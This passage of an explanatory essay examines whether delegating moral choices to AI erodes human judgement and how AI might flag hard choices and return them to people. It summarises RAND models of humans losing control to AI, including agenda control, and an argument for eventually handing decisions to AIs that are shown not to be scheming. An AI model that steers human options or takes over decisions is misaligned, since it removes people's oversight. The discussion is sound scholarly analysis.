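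Some users complained about messages they had sent on Claude's advice. One theme was "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people still had their own judgement but had ignored it. Sharma and colleagues say they measure what happens to users in a given situation, not users' underlying capacities, so their study can't confirm or refute the practice argument.

### Do people feel less responsible?

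There is less evidence on this question. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people received advice to be honest or dishonest, written by an AI or by a person. They followed the AI's advice to be dishonest but not its advice to be honest, and human advice had the same effect. Telling people that an algorithm had written the advice didn't reduce the effect of the dishonest advice.

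If participants had simply been deferring to the AI, they should have followed its advice to be honest as well as its advice to cheat. They seem instead to have wanted to cheat and welcomed the advice as an excuse, which is how the researchers interpret the result. They knew what honesty required, so their judgement may have been working well.

Research on how people feel when they rely on AI is suggestive at best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which a group of "over-reliers" put in less effort when using AI decision support and felt they had less agency and less choice. However, people who already feel that they have little control may rely on AI most. Some of the Claude users who regretted their messages blamed the assistant, with remarks such as "you made me do stupid things".

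Feeling less responsible could still weaken judgement indirectly. If the graduate sends her flatmate a hurtful message that her assistant wrote, and blames the assistant, she may not ask herself what she should have noticed, and so may learn nothing from the mistake. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

### A model of how groups lose control

Some writing on lost agency is mathematical and contains no observations of people. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who settle the group's choice when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

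In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the five seats, nine of the ten include at least one AI. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

They describe three ways people could lose control. Organisations may remove people from a decision, or they may give AI systems a say in it, as in the committee. Or an AI may control the agenda by shaping which options people see. In that case, all five members could be human and every trio would still be decisive, but only over the options the AI had let through. The process ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so the coalition's membership matters as well as its size.

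The model provides a way to describe a loss of control and specifies what to count, but it doesn't show whether people are losing control, how quickly, or whether their judgement gets worse as a result. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the loss could be permanent partly because people who have depended on AI might no longer have the skills to take control back. He assumes something like the conclusion of the practice argument, so the model can't be evidence for that conclusion.

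Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. A falling rate might mean that people had stopped thinking or that the recommendations had improved. Telling which would require a separate test of people's judgement.

The model is about collective decisions, but the graduate is making an individual one. Agenda control is the part of the model closest to her case, since her assistant could leave philosophy off a list of careers.

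### Has anyone measured moral skill over time?

The evidence apparently does not show that AI use causes a loss of judgement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the literature on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews. The closest thing to a test it describes is a classroom study by Ivanov, which lacked full random assignment and found a modest link between AI and students' development.

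The studies that measured skill directly tested detecting adenomas, working with fractions and doing schoolwork. Those closest to morality measured opinions, intentions or whether people took advice, and followed participants for two or three weeks at most. The practice argument therefore rests on an analogy between moral judgement and other skills, and the evidence about those skills is mixed. The evidence justifies some concern, particularly about young people, but nobody can yet say whether AI use weakens moral judgement, or by how much.

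### A study that would test the practice argument

The hardest part would be measuring moral skill. Researchers can't mark moral answers the way they mark fractions, and scoring people by their agreement with a panel of philosophers would mostly measure whether they share the panel's opinions. But researchers could test the parts of moral skill that can be assessed without settling a disputed moral question.

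Researchers could test whether a participant notices what matters by having her read about a woman whose sister keeps phoning, with hints that the sister is in trouble, and say what she would do. They would record whether she picked up the hints without prompting. They could also test whether she responds to the right details. Her judgement should change if they replace a promise with a joke, but not if they change only people's names. To see how she acts, they could have an actor play an upset friend. They could also ask her real friends and flatmates, who wouldn't know which group she was in, whether she listens and apologises when she should. Each round of tests would use new situations, and she would not have her phone.

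The researchers would randomly assign each participant one of two assistants to use for a year. The first would answer questions about how to treat other people and write messages to them. The second would help with everything else, from visa rules to recipes, but would leave those choices to the user. Both groups would use AI but would differ mainly in how much moral judgement they delegated. Some participants would break the rules by using another chatbot, so the researchers would have to track this and compare the groups as originally assigned.

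Researchers should recruit both eighteen-year-olds and people over fifty. A decline among the older people using the first assistant would mean they had lost a skill. If the younger ones improved, but less than others their age, they would have failed to acquire one.

The researchers would test everyone at the start, after six months and after a year. Then they would give everyone the second assistant for a month and test them again. If the difference between the groups disappeared in that month, people had probably lost confidence or got out of the habit of making an effort. If it remained, a loss of ability would be more likely.

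Participants would also keep a diary of the choices about other people that they made themselves, to test the assumption that nothing makes up for the lost practice. If people with the first assistant still made as many such choices as anyone else, the practice argument would fail for them, however much they had delegated.

The study would have to be large. The difference in Liu and colleagues' second experiment was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Two assistants and two age groups make four groups, so the study would need nearly 1,600 people, or about 2,000 if a fifth of them drop out. That would be expensive but not unrealistic. Luettgau and colleagues had a larger sample and kept about 95% of it for two to three weeks, though keeping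 people for a year would be much harder.

The experiment also raises an ethical problem because, if the practice argument is right, the first assistant would harm the people who received it, some of whom would still be learning how to treat others at their age. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting only people who already delegate such choices and asking half of them to stop. They would learn whether judgement recovers when people start using it again, but they would have to infer how it had declined.

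## Can an AI be built to recognise hard choices and hand them back?

It may take years to find out whether delegating choices weakens people's judgement. But Chang's distortion argument is about a fault in the machines, which engineers could start correcting now if she is right.

In her New Statesman column *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) complains that AI allows only two possibilities in a decision. Either one option is better and you should choose it, or the options are equally good and you can flip a coin. If two careers are on a par, neither is true. She adds that AI wrongly treats values as quantities with a common unit. She also worries that AI could be so efficient that we let it make more and more decisions until we "forget" how to make good ones. This is the worry behind the practice argument, and she states it more directly here than in her later interviews.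 She gives no evidence for it, and most of the column is about distortion.

A single false ranking may do little harm. Suppose John and Mary are on a par for a job and an algorithm ranks John first. The company has one vacancy, so one of them has to lose, and John will do the job well. In *how to think rationally*, Chang finds the harm in later decisions that build on the ranking as a data point, which leave Mary with lower pay, a home in a depressed area and no car loan.

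This chain of events depends not only on parity but also on a system that stores the ranking as a fact about Mary, and on others that trust it. If the company had tossed a coin and recorded that John was better, Mary would have fared just as badly. But a fixed rule, unlike a coin toss, settles every such case the same way. If hundreds of employers use a program that slightly favours productivity, the same sort of person is rejected by all of them, even though each employer was choosing between candidates on a par. That is probably the best argument for Chang's claim that forced rankings, at scale, amount to misalignment.

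### How a machine could tell that a choice is hard

Wang calls the machines' inability to recognise hard choices the identification problem. Software that gives each option a single score cannot recognise them. Other software uses Pareto optimisation, which lists every option that no other option matches or beats on all counts. Wang points out that this list can include options nobody finds it hard to choose between. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because each offers something the other doesn't.

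Wang suggests running many scoring models side by side, each with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the machine ranks it first. If they all score the options equally, the machine treats them as equal. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury in which each member holds one permissible ranking. Wang offers the design as a concept and has not tested whether engineers could build it.

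Chang's example is a company choosing between Adam and Biff. Adam is loyal and everyone loves him, but he works rather slowly. Biff is hugely productive but a poor team player, and you wouldn't want to have a beer with him. A conventional system ranks one above the other or flips a coin. In Chang's design, the Parity Model, the machine can report that the two are on a par. The hiring committee then has to decide which value it can stand behind.

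Wang's method might handle this case as follows, using invented numbers. Adam scores 8 for teamwork and 5 for productivity, and Biff scores 4 and 9. The two weights add up to 1, and the weight on productivity can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If it is 0.4, Adam's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8.

| Weight on productivity | Adam | Biff | Biff with productivity of 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
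| 0.45 | 6.65 | 6.25 | 6.48 |
| 0.50 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.60 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

Adam leads at one end of the range of weights and Biff at the other, so the machine flags the case and returns it to the committee. If Biff's productivity rises to 9.5, his score improves at every weight, but Adam still leads at 0.4, so the machine still flags the case. Similarly, whipped cream improved the apple pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. A conventional program with the weight fixed at 0.5 would have rated the two men equal at first and put Biff ahead after the half-point increase.

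Now suppose the committee commits to teamwork, and this narrows the range to between 0.40 and 0.45. Adam is ahead of even the improved Biff across that whole range, so the machine can accurately rank him first.

The numbers also fit Chang's rule that a commitment cannot overturn given reasons. A third candidate with 7 for teamwork and 9 for productivity would beat Adam at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so no commitment within that range could make Adam the better choice. The numbers suggest an answer to the puzzle of how strong a created reason is. A half-hearted commitment that narrowed the range only to between 0.40 and 0.55 would leave Biff ahead at the upper end, and the choice would still be hard. On this model the committee decides how strongly to commit, up to a limit, but the model doesn't explain who or what sets that limit.

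### Does the flag mean parity?

Chang would say that Adam and Biff are on a par, but a theorist of vagueness could use the same numbers. For Broome, each weight in the range could be one acceptable way of making "better hire" precise, and there would be no fact about which man is better. Someone who thinks hard choices come from ignorance could say that one weight is correct but nobody knows which. Engineers already treat ranges of weights this way in a technique called robust optimisation. Wang says his proposal differs because it assumes that no single set of weights is correct. That changes what the weights represent, but the program would still flag the same choices.

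The committee's next step should depend on which interpretation is correct. If the committee lacks information, it should look for evidence about how much productivity matters to the business. If "better hire" is vague, it may settle on one meaning. If the men are on a par, it can commit to one of them.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says her objection to flipping a coin applies only to parity, not to uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. She compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, but that is a special case. An employer who thinks Biff is probably the better hire has a reason to choose him, and if a phone call to Biff's last manager would settle the question, the employer should make the call rather than flip a coin.

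Returning the case to people can make sense on all three views, so a company could adopt the design without taking sides in the philosophical dispute. For the same reason, the design could work very well without giving anyone grounds to believe in a fourth relation.

### Where the scores come from

Chang told Cherwell that AI models need "a fundamental rewiring of their architecture". The Adam and Biff example suggests that some software would need much less, because a program that already uses weights can run again with different ones. Getting the 8 and the 5 right would be harder than changing the weights.

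Chang sees two mistakes in AI design, according to Cheng's report of her 2025 talk. One is to assume that one option must be better or the two equal. The other is to use a measurable stand-in for a value. For example, a hiring algorithm may look for CVs that resemble those of current staff, and so mark down applicants merely for coming from a different background. Chang argues that no such stand-in tracks a value across a wide range of circumstances. She wants "value-based" AI that mostly processes evaluative facts directly, in small systems that each deal with a distinct kind of normative problem.

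If Adam's 8 for teamwork measured only how closely he resembled the existing team, the machine would have made a mistake before it compared him with anyone. Running it with many different weights would not correct that mistake, so it might flag an easy choice as hard or miss a hard one.

In *how to think rationally*, Chang suggests letting machine learning rank job candidates only by narrow criteria, such as a test score or a human manager's performance review, because bias enters mostly through broad goals like "best hire overall". Narrow criteria are easier to inspect, but they don't fully avoid the problem. A test score is still a stand-in for ability, and a prejudiced manager's reviews will reflect that prejudice.

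Chang also hopes that committees will be less biased when they discuss which values to stand behind than when they assess individual applicants. But in her example the committee already has Adam's and Biff's dossiers, so members who like Adam can convince themselves that they are deeply committed to team spirit because it favours him. Members would be more trustworthy if they had to commit to values before knowing which applicant those values would favour, though they might then find it harder to know what they could stand behind.

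### The Oxford project

Chang has a Systemic AI Safety grant from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, to develop the idea. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes. The team includes engineers, a researcher from Google DeepMind and the logician Kit Fine. The Faculty calls the project relatively modest and says it uses simplified "toy" models.

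One part of the project deals with recruitment. The system applies an employer's criteria, flags hard choices, and prompts people to clarify what matters most to them. Their answers shape the algorithm from then on. Another part uses language models to help individuals. The team is prototyping an app that would take a choice like the graduate's, identify whether it is hard, go through the values at stake, and draw out commitments that might settle it. Unlike an assistant that recommends law, the app is meant to leave the final decision to her.

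The team does not appear to have published results yet. The 2025 talk included a sketch of a possible design, which the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford describes as a hybrid of machine learning and symbolic systems (programs that use explicit rules). In February 2026, Chang described the fix to Cherwell as expensive and still to come. Goodman, who argued that parity sets a hard limit on AI, is leading a related early-stage project to give senior American and British commanders personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices they face in war games and in the field.

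Chang uses a military example to explain why she wants more than ordinary human oversight. She imagines a president considering a drone strike that may kill a wanted terrorist but may also kill innocent people. Even if he can veto the strike, an algorithm that has weighed the innocent deaths against killing the terrorist may rank striking above not striking. He then has to overrule a recommendation, when the algorithm should have flagged the trade-off as his to make. In the Parity Model, the machine gives no overall ranking in such a case.

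### Does deep learning assume that one option must be better?

Stephen Downes, who writes on education and technology, replied on his website to Chang's New Statesman column. He denied that AI assumes "that in a decision, there are only two possibilities". He argued that deep learning systems, which learn from examples through many layers of simple calculations, weigh "multiple complex possibilities, just as humans do". In his view, they also pick up the values that people actually show in their behaviour, which makes them unpredictable, conflicted and dangerous, as people are.

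Weighing many things isn't enough to answer Chang, because the program that scored Adam and Biff could weigh a hundred qualities and still end with one number for each man. But Downes is right that we can't infer what a trained system does from an assumption its designers made, and recent evidence supports him. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven language models repeatedly chose between cities by population, atoms by half-life, jokes by quality, and groups of people in the path of a runaway car. No single scale of preference, even a noisy one, could explain the inconsistencies in their choices. A mixture of several orderings predicted new choices better.

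This looks a little like the jury in Wang's proposal, but it is not yet recognition of parity. If the jokes are on a par, a model that prefers one in the morning and the other in the afternoon has given two false rankings. To avoid the distortion, it would have to detect that its rankings disagree and report the disagreement instead of an answer.

### Do language models already report close calls?

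Machines can report that a choice is hard, as Wang grants, though how reliably they do so is a separate question. Chang's claim that current technology makes no room for hard choices is therefore too broad if it is about what machines can report.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked several models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it in many of the scenarios, but the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but they remained much more decisive than people.

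The researchers then trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. These models began to express indecision, but often on the wrong cases. More than 60% of their undecided answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided. Some of these mismatches are unavoidable because people disagree about which cases are hard, and no model could match them all.

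None of this tests for parity. Chang objects to coin tosses, so a model that recognised parity between two patients might well refuse to flip a coin. Another wording, "Both patients are too similar", fits parity even less well, since options on a par are typically very different. A fairer test would include the answer that neither patient has the stronger claim, that their claims are not equal, and that somebody has to decide what to stand behind.

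Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler failure. They told models how someone ranked various items and asked questions that the ranking did not answer. For instance, if you know only that a person likes apples best, then pears, then plums, you cannot tell whether she would rather have an apple alone or a pear and a plum together. The models nearly always assumed that the person would prefer the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty, and they seldom mentioned this assumption. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient.

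The missing fact in such a case is what the person wants, so the case involves ignorance, not parity. Developers have also since replaced the tested models with stronger ones, which may do better. The tests still show two opposite ways an assistant can fail. It can invent a weighting and present the result as the answer, or it can learn that "it depends" is a safe reply.

Suppose the graduate's assistant answers that law and philosophy are a close call. She could test this with the small improvement argument by asking again with a slightly higher salary for the legal career. If the assistant rates the careers as nearly equal, it should now recommend law. If it still ranks neither above the other, while rating the legal career as better with the higher salary than without it, its answers are consistent with parity, but also with vagueness and ignorance, as were the answers of Messerli and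 Reuter's participants.

Wang doubts that developers could train models to label such cases well. Like Villiger, he thinks behaviour reveals too little. He adds that few people know the concept of incommensurability, his wider term for what Chang calls parity, and that leaving the labels to experts would be undemocratic. But developers could use the small improvement test, which needs no experts. They could ask ordinary people to compare two options, then to compare them again with one slightly improved, and train a model on the pattern of their answers. This would separate hard choices from ties, though it would not settle which theory is right.

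He also has a more basic objection. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons people have, and machines don't respond to reasons, so he thinks it unhelpful to judge machines by her definition. This seems mistaken if the machine only reports that a choice is hard. A program could correctly report that someone's reasons have run out without having any of its own, just as a smoke alarm can detect fire without fearing it. His objection is stronger against a machine that tries to settle the choice.

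### How often should the machine hand choices back?

Chang wants "really broad conditions" for when a choice counts as hard, so that many choices come back to people. How many come back depends on the range of weights. Suppose one candidate in each pair leads in teamwork and the other in productivity, and each lead is independently and equally likely to be any size up to the same maximum. The machine would flag a third of these pairs with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and two thirds with weights from 0.25 to 0.75. With the wider range, an employer with thousands of applicants might save very little work, and a tired committee would probably start approving whichever candidate was listed first.

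An AI can also flag a choice as hard when it isn't. If the assistant told a woman with a violent husband that staying and leaving were on a par, it would distort the values at stake as badly as any forced ranking, and more dangerously. Villiger proposes three signs of potential parity: the values differ in kind, neither option dominates, and the data fit several equally good explanations of what the person wants. The example of the Holocaust and the cake already shows the first two signs, so identifying parity depends almost entirely on the third. An AI that cautiously flagged every conflict between different values would often be wrong.

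Chang told Cherwell that we should accept the cost, whatever it is. She argues that if engineers had built machines that could not represent equality, we would obviously change them, and that we should do the same for parity. But such a machine would only rank one of two identical cans of soup above the other, and hardly anyone would pay to correct that. Whether a correction is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents, which is probably large in hiring and small in choosing a sandwich.

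Sometimes people cannot take the choice back. Wang points out that a self-driving car may meet many hard trade-offs, and a driver who had to settle each one would be in more danger. He thinks the same probably holds for algorithmic trading and for some medical and military uses. He also asks why we should require AI to recognise hard choices and hand them back when we have never required this of ordinary software. He answers that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised, so failing to do this matters more.

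His example of liver transplants suggests a partial solution to the problem of speed. Sharing organs across greater distances gives the sickest patients fairer access, but it lengthens transport and raises costs. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules on American data, identified those that no other rule beat on every count, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once they have chosen, a program can rank patients as soon as an organ arrives. People make the hard choice when they pick the rule, with time to debate it, and don't have to make it again for each organ.

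Commitments in the Parity Model could save time in a similar way, because the committee's decision about Adam and Biff carries over to later candidates. If the range stays between 0.40 and 0.45, the machine would flag only about 8% of the pairs described above. But next year's committee may have different members, who never committed to teamwork and may not know that anyone did. On Chang's view, people can withdraw a commitment at any time, so the machine would have to keep asking the committee whether this one still stands. Otherwise it would go back to ranking candidates by a weight that none of the current members had chosen.

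If no person can decide and a random pick seems wrong, the remaining option is for the machine to resolve the choice itself. Wang calls this the resolution problem, because he knows of no technology that lets a machine change its own objectives as people do. Some systems revise their own goals to some extent, but only within a framework that humans designed. He leaves open whether anyone should try to go further, because a machine that could change its own objectives would be harder to understand and might adopt ones we don't want.

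### The choices developers make first

Before the machine flags the choice between Adam and Biff as hard, someone has already chosen the criteria (teamwork and productivity), how to measure them, and the range allowed for the weight (0.4 to 0.6). If the developers left out patience with difficult customers, the machine will never consider it when flagging choices. The committee may believe it is making the whole hard choice when it is making only the part the developers left open.

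Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, are concerned with these earlier decisions. They borrow the idea of parity from Chang but apply it to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, and so treat hard choices as political. They find such choices at four stages of development:

- **Deciding what the system is for.** Developers must include enough of the people it affects to make the result legitimate, and still reach a decision.
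- **Choosing what it represents.** A hiring tool may leave out something that matters, or include something it shouldn't, such as a postcode that stands in for race.
- **Optimising and testing it.** A tool may meet its written specification and still treat applicants badly in a real office.
- **Putting it to use.** Those it affects need some way to complain or to leave.

Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent throughout the process, so that developers don't settle these matters for everyone else. People should be able to challenge the terms on which a system works as well as its results. If disagreement persists, developers should keep open the option of not building the system.

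This remedy is broader than Chang's, but it changes the meaning of her terms. If managers want the tool to favour productivity and staff want it to favour teamwork, each side may find the choice easy. Their interests conflict, and they might settle the matter by bargaining or a vote without anyone facing options on a par. Dobbe and colleagues also define a commitment as a pledge from developers to the people affected, which Chang would call a promise.

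Their point about power holds whichever terms are used. A company that sells the hiring tool to a thousand employers could set the range so narrowly that the machine almost never flags a case, and the employers would see only a list of names with no sign of doubt. They couldn't tell whether the machine was handing back their hard choices unless they knew the range and could change it.

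## When is it reasonable to let an AI advise or decide?

An AI that returns hard choices to people can still make the easy ones. Atay Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, proposes much the same division as a general rule. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, he argues that whether to delegate a choice to an AI depends on the structure of the choice, meaning how the options compare and which values are at stake.

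Kozlovski reaches this view by rejecting two simpler rules. The first is to delegate small decisions, such as which toothpaste to buy, and keep important ones, such as whom to marry. But we already let software trade stocks and drive cars, where a great deal is at stake. The second is to keep personal decisions and delegate impersonal ones. Kozlovski replies that if there were a correct answer about which job is ideal for you, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision affects you personally. And some impersonal questions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce health care should go to the worst-off patients or to those who would benefit most.

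### An insurance policy, a career and a hospital bed

Suppose the graduate needs health insurance, and one of two policies costs less and covers more. An assistant can read both contracts and choose for her, and she loses nothing she would want to keep.

The case is different if law and philosophy are on a par. Kozlovski says an algorithm that picks one would be easy to write, but that a graduate who followed it would give up the power to shape her rational identity. He warns that people who delegate their hard choices become "marionettes of an artificial master". This is harsher than Chang's account supports. She counts drifting as rational, and someone who lets an assistant pick one career has not delegated all her other choices.

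Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients. One is sicker, and the other is more likely to recover. An AI may estimate their chances better than a tired doctor can, but Kozlovski thinks society has to decide which patient to put first. Parity would explain why the AI can't find the answer, but not who should give one. On Chang's account, a doctor who commits to helping the worst off creates a reason only for herself, and the patient who loses the bed never shared her commitment. He can fairly ask for a rule that applies to everyone and was chosen openly by someone answerable to the public. Once a health authority has chosen a rule, software can apply it at any hour, but people should still do the choosing, mainly because someone has to answer for it.

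The structure of a choice can't be the whole test, though. A competent patient may refuse the better of two treatments, and her doctors have to respect that even when they know it is better for her. So it does matter whether a decision is personal, because that affects who has the right to make it. It can also be worth making easy choices ourselves for the practice.

Kozlovski's rule also requires people to know the structure of a choice before they delegate it, and often they don't. The graduate might sensibly ask an assistant whether her choice is hard. The stakes matter here too, because bad advice about insurance costs her some money, while a false report that law is clearly better could keep her from a career she would have loved.

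### The case for deference

In late 2024 a joke spread online about "Claude Boys", high school students who carry an AI everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. Hundreds of people then adopted the identity, according to Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*. The institute, which supports people building AI for human flourishing, rejects this way of living but first gives four arguments for it. People give too little weight to how many are affected, and care more about one victim they can identify than about many they can't. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. They fail to coordinate on problems such as pandemics. And they choose badly even by their own standards, for instance by eating and drinking too much. If an AI did better in all these ways, wanting to decide for yourself would seem to be another bias.

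The argument for letting an AI decide is strongest when our mistakes harm other people. A doctor might have to decide each night which of two patients gets a bed, in cases where one of them clearly has the stronger claim. If she is right on 85 nights out of 100 and an AI would be right on 95, then relying on her own judgement means that ten more patients lose a bed they should have had. She could tell their families that deciding for herself keeps her judgement sharp or makes her the person she is, but neither reason would be much comfort to them. If an AI were also better at moral judgement, the same objection would apply to anyone who overruled it on a moral question for the sake of their own growth.

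In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) applies this reasoning to society's biggest decisions, arguing that AIs could become more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and much faster. Past societies routinely committed terrible wrongs, and the blogger thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. The blogger adds that voters already hand power to representatives, and that nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments researchers develop.

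Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand power to AIs yet. Before doing so, people would need strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming. The AIs would also need to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and coherent, which current models are not. They should first prove themselves on lesser decisions, such as running a company.

Skill at philosophy would be the hardest of these to check. A biopsy can show whether a program read a scan correctly, but no comparable test can show whether the worst off should come first. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI surpasses the best humans. But philosophers disagree about the questions where guidance would matter most, and an AI could impress all of them by arguing well without being right. The Cosmos Institute adds that if we have almost no idea what the best future looks like, we can't be confident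 about which principle the AI should follow.

These doubts about how much to trust an AI's moral conclusions do not excuse ignoring it when it points out something people can check for themselves. If it shows a manager that she marks down applicants with foreign names, she can't defend her rankings by saying they are her own.

### What is there to defer to?

Chang can accept much of this, since on her view a commitment can't overturn given reasons. If the AI reliably identifies which patient has the stronger claim to the bed, her account gives the doctor no reason to ignore its advice.

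When options are on a par, however, no judge can choose better than another, because there is no better option to identify. Even the best possible judge of careers would tell the graduate that neither law nor philosophy was better. She might do well to believe this, but she would still have to choose.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how many choices are hard. Someone who thinks the correct moral theory ranks every option will find hardly any hard choices, while Chang thinks they are very common. Bentham's Bulldog hopes AIs will discover the moral truth if there is one. But parity could be part of that truth, in which case a perfectly informed AI would tell us that some options are on a par.

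Bentham's Bulldog proposes that if there is no moral truth, AIs should act on a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. A theory that half of humanity would end up accepting would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. Chang's account suggests the objection that this would treat a forecast of people's decisions as though they had already made them.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that what you would want on reflection gives you a reason now. If you are about to drink poison, and would put the glass down if you knew, you already have a reason to put it down. That is right about the poison, which was in the glass before anyone reflected and so provides a given reason. But a will-based reason doesn't exist until someone commits.

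The Cosmos Institute's reply to the case for deference goes further than Chang's. It holds that struggling with decisions and learning from mistakes are part of a good life, so people who get perfect results without doing any of the work remain undeveloped. This would apply to easy choices as well as hard ones. It is a fair point about how the graduate runs her own life, but it doesn't help the doctor, because her patients would suffer from the mistakes she learned from.

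### When other people bear the cost

The value of choosing for yourself can justify a worse result for you, but it rarely justifies imposing one on someone else. The graduate may turn down a career that would have suited her better, while a father should not refuse a treatment his child needs just because he wants to make the decision himself.

Careers affect other people too. Suppose an assistant tells the graduate that as a lawyer she could give enough money to charity to save many lives. She ought to hear this, because it is a serious reason. But the assistant has changed the covering consideration from how good each career is for her to how much good she could do for everyone. Law may do more good for everyone even if the two careers are on a par for her. Moral theories differ on how much of her life she owes to strangers, and if the assistant just ranks law first, it has answered that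 question for her without telling her. If she were paying her younger brother's rent, he would have a stronger claim on her than strangers do, and committing to philosophy wouldn't remove it.

Other people's interests can also count against deferring to an AI, because somebody has to be able to notice when it goes wrong. Hospitals let trainees make decisions under supervision, although this is somewhat worse for today's patients, so that there will be competent doctors later. They would have the same reason to keep doctors making decisions even if an AI usually did better. Here the purpose of practice is to protect patients, and the doctor's own growth matters only as a means to that.

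A society in which everyone follows the same system may also stop learning. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, compares good collective judgement to science and markets, where many people try different things and adjust to the results. He thinks the ability to adapt matters more in the long run than whether current practice is correct. For example, an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan by default may help most of them today. But the staff get less practice at planning for retirement, and may cope badly when the economy changes and the default no longer suits them.

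### An assistant that works like a tutor

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks modern life presents more decisions than anyone can handle alone, so people who refuse AI's help may become ineffective. But those who accept the wrong kind of help may end up with "autocomplete for life", in which they follow a system's priorities instead of their own. He wants to build assistants that work like a good philosophy tutor.

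The idea depends on the fact that a question can change your mind and still leave the new view your own. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone then asks whether a man knows the time if he looks at a stopped watch showing noon when it happens to be noon. You will probably decide that he doesn't, and give up your definition. Your new view is your own whether the question came from Socrates or a machine, because you answered it yourself.

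Koralus says that reasoning aims at "erotetic equilibrium" (erotetic means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if you would keep it no matter which questions you considered from an appropriate range, so you don't have to consider them all. For example, if you have stocked your fridge with care, you can eat what is in it without much thought, because you would probably make the same choice after reflection. If the fridge contains mostly cake and champagne, reflection would probably change your choice.

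Even accurate information can disturb this. A delivery app that shows the most popular dish of the day may make a hurried customer worry about missing out, and so choose something he would reject on reflection. Koralus concludes that, besides asking questions, an assistant must aim to help the user reach a view that will last, and that it can do so only if it seeks the truth itself.

A tutor of this kind could help the graduate. It might ask whom she is trying to please, and law might look less attractive once she had answered. But if the careers are on a par, the judgement that lasts, however many questions the tutor asks, will be that neither is better. On Koralus's account, she can stop asking, just as people enjoying dinner with friends don't have to consider whether there are even lovelier friends at another table. He doesn't explain, though, how she should go on from there. He cites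 Chang for the idea that we partly *discover* our values and reasons by making decisions, but on her view we also create some of them.

Koralus says that the tutor's opinions guide which questions the student considers, though the student remains free to answer them differently. This is a weakness in a hard choice, because the questions affect which features the graduate has in mind when she commits, and there is no right answer that could expose a slanted selection. Koralus would give users ownership of their assistants, strict privacy, and a market in which they could choose between sets of questions. These measures would protect her from a company or government that wanted to steer her, but would do less to keep her from choosing an assistant that asks only the questions she likes.

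### An assistant that remembers what you wanted

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, wants an assistant to know its user well. His example is a choice between careers in philosophy, law and botany, which he treats as hard in Chang's sense. General remarks about the examined life or the service of justice are of little use to someone facing this choice. A personalised adviser could help her work out whether the choice really is hard, remind her of earlier commitments, and show what each career would mean in her circumstances, but Lang says it should not make the decision.

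In his design, the assistant uses what the user says, and perhaps records of what she does, to build one model of who she is and another of who she hopes to become. It gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them.

Lang's Anchoring Problem arises when someone disowns a value she had said she wanted to live by, and her AI assistant must decide whether to believe her. Suppose a woman has told her assistant that she wants to be a vegetarian. A host offers her meat, and she asks the assistant what to do. It reminds her of her goal, and she replies that she doesn't hold that value. The assistant may have misunderstood her originally, her values may have changed, or she may be making excuses. If it always believes her, it will indulge every lapse, but if it never does, it will hold her to an ideal she has outgrown.

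His answer is "co-reasoning", in which the assistant and the user give each other reasons and can question them. The assistant might ask the user whether she ever held the value, what she felt when it reminded her of it, and what has changed since. It asks for a fuller explanation of a sudden and important change than of a small one. It can't veto her decision, but it can decline to revise its picture of her until she has justified the change.

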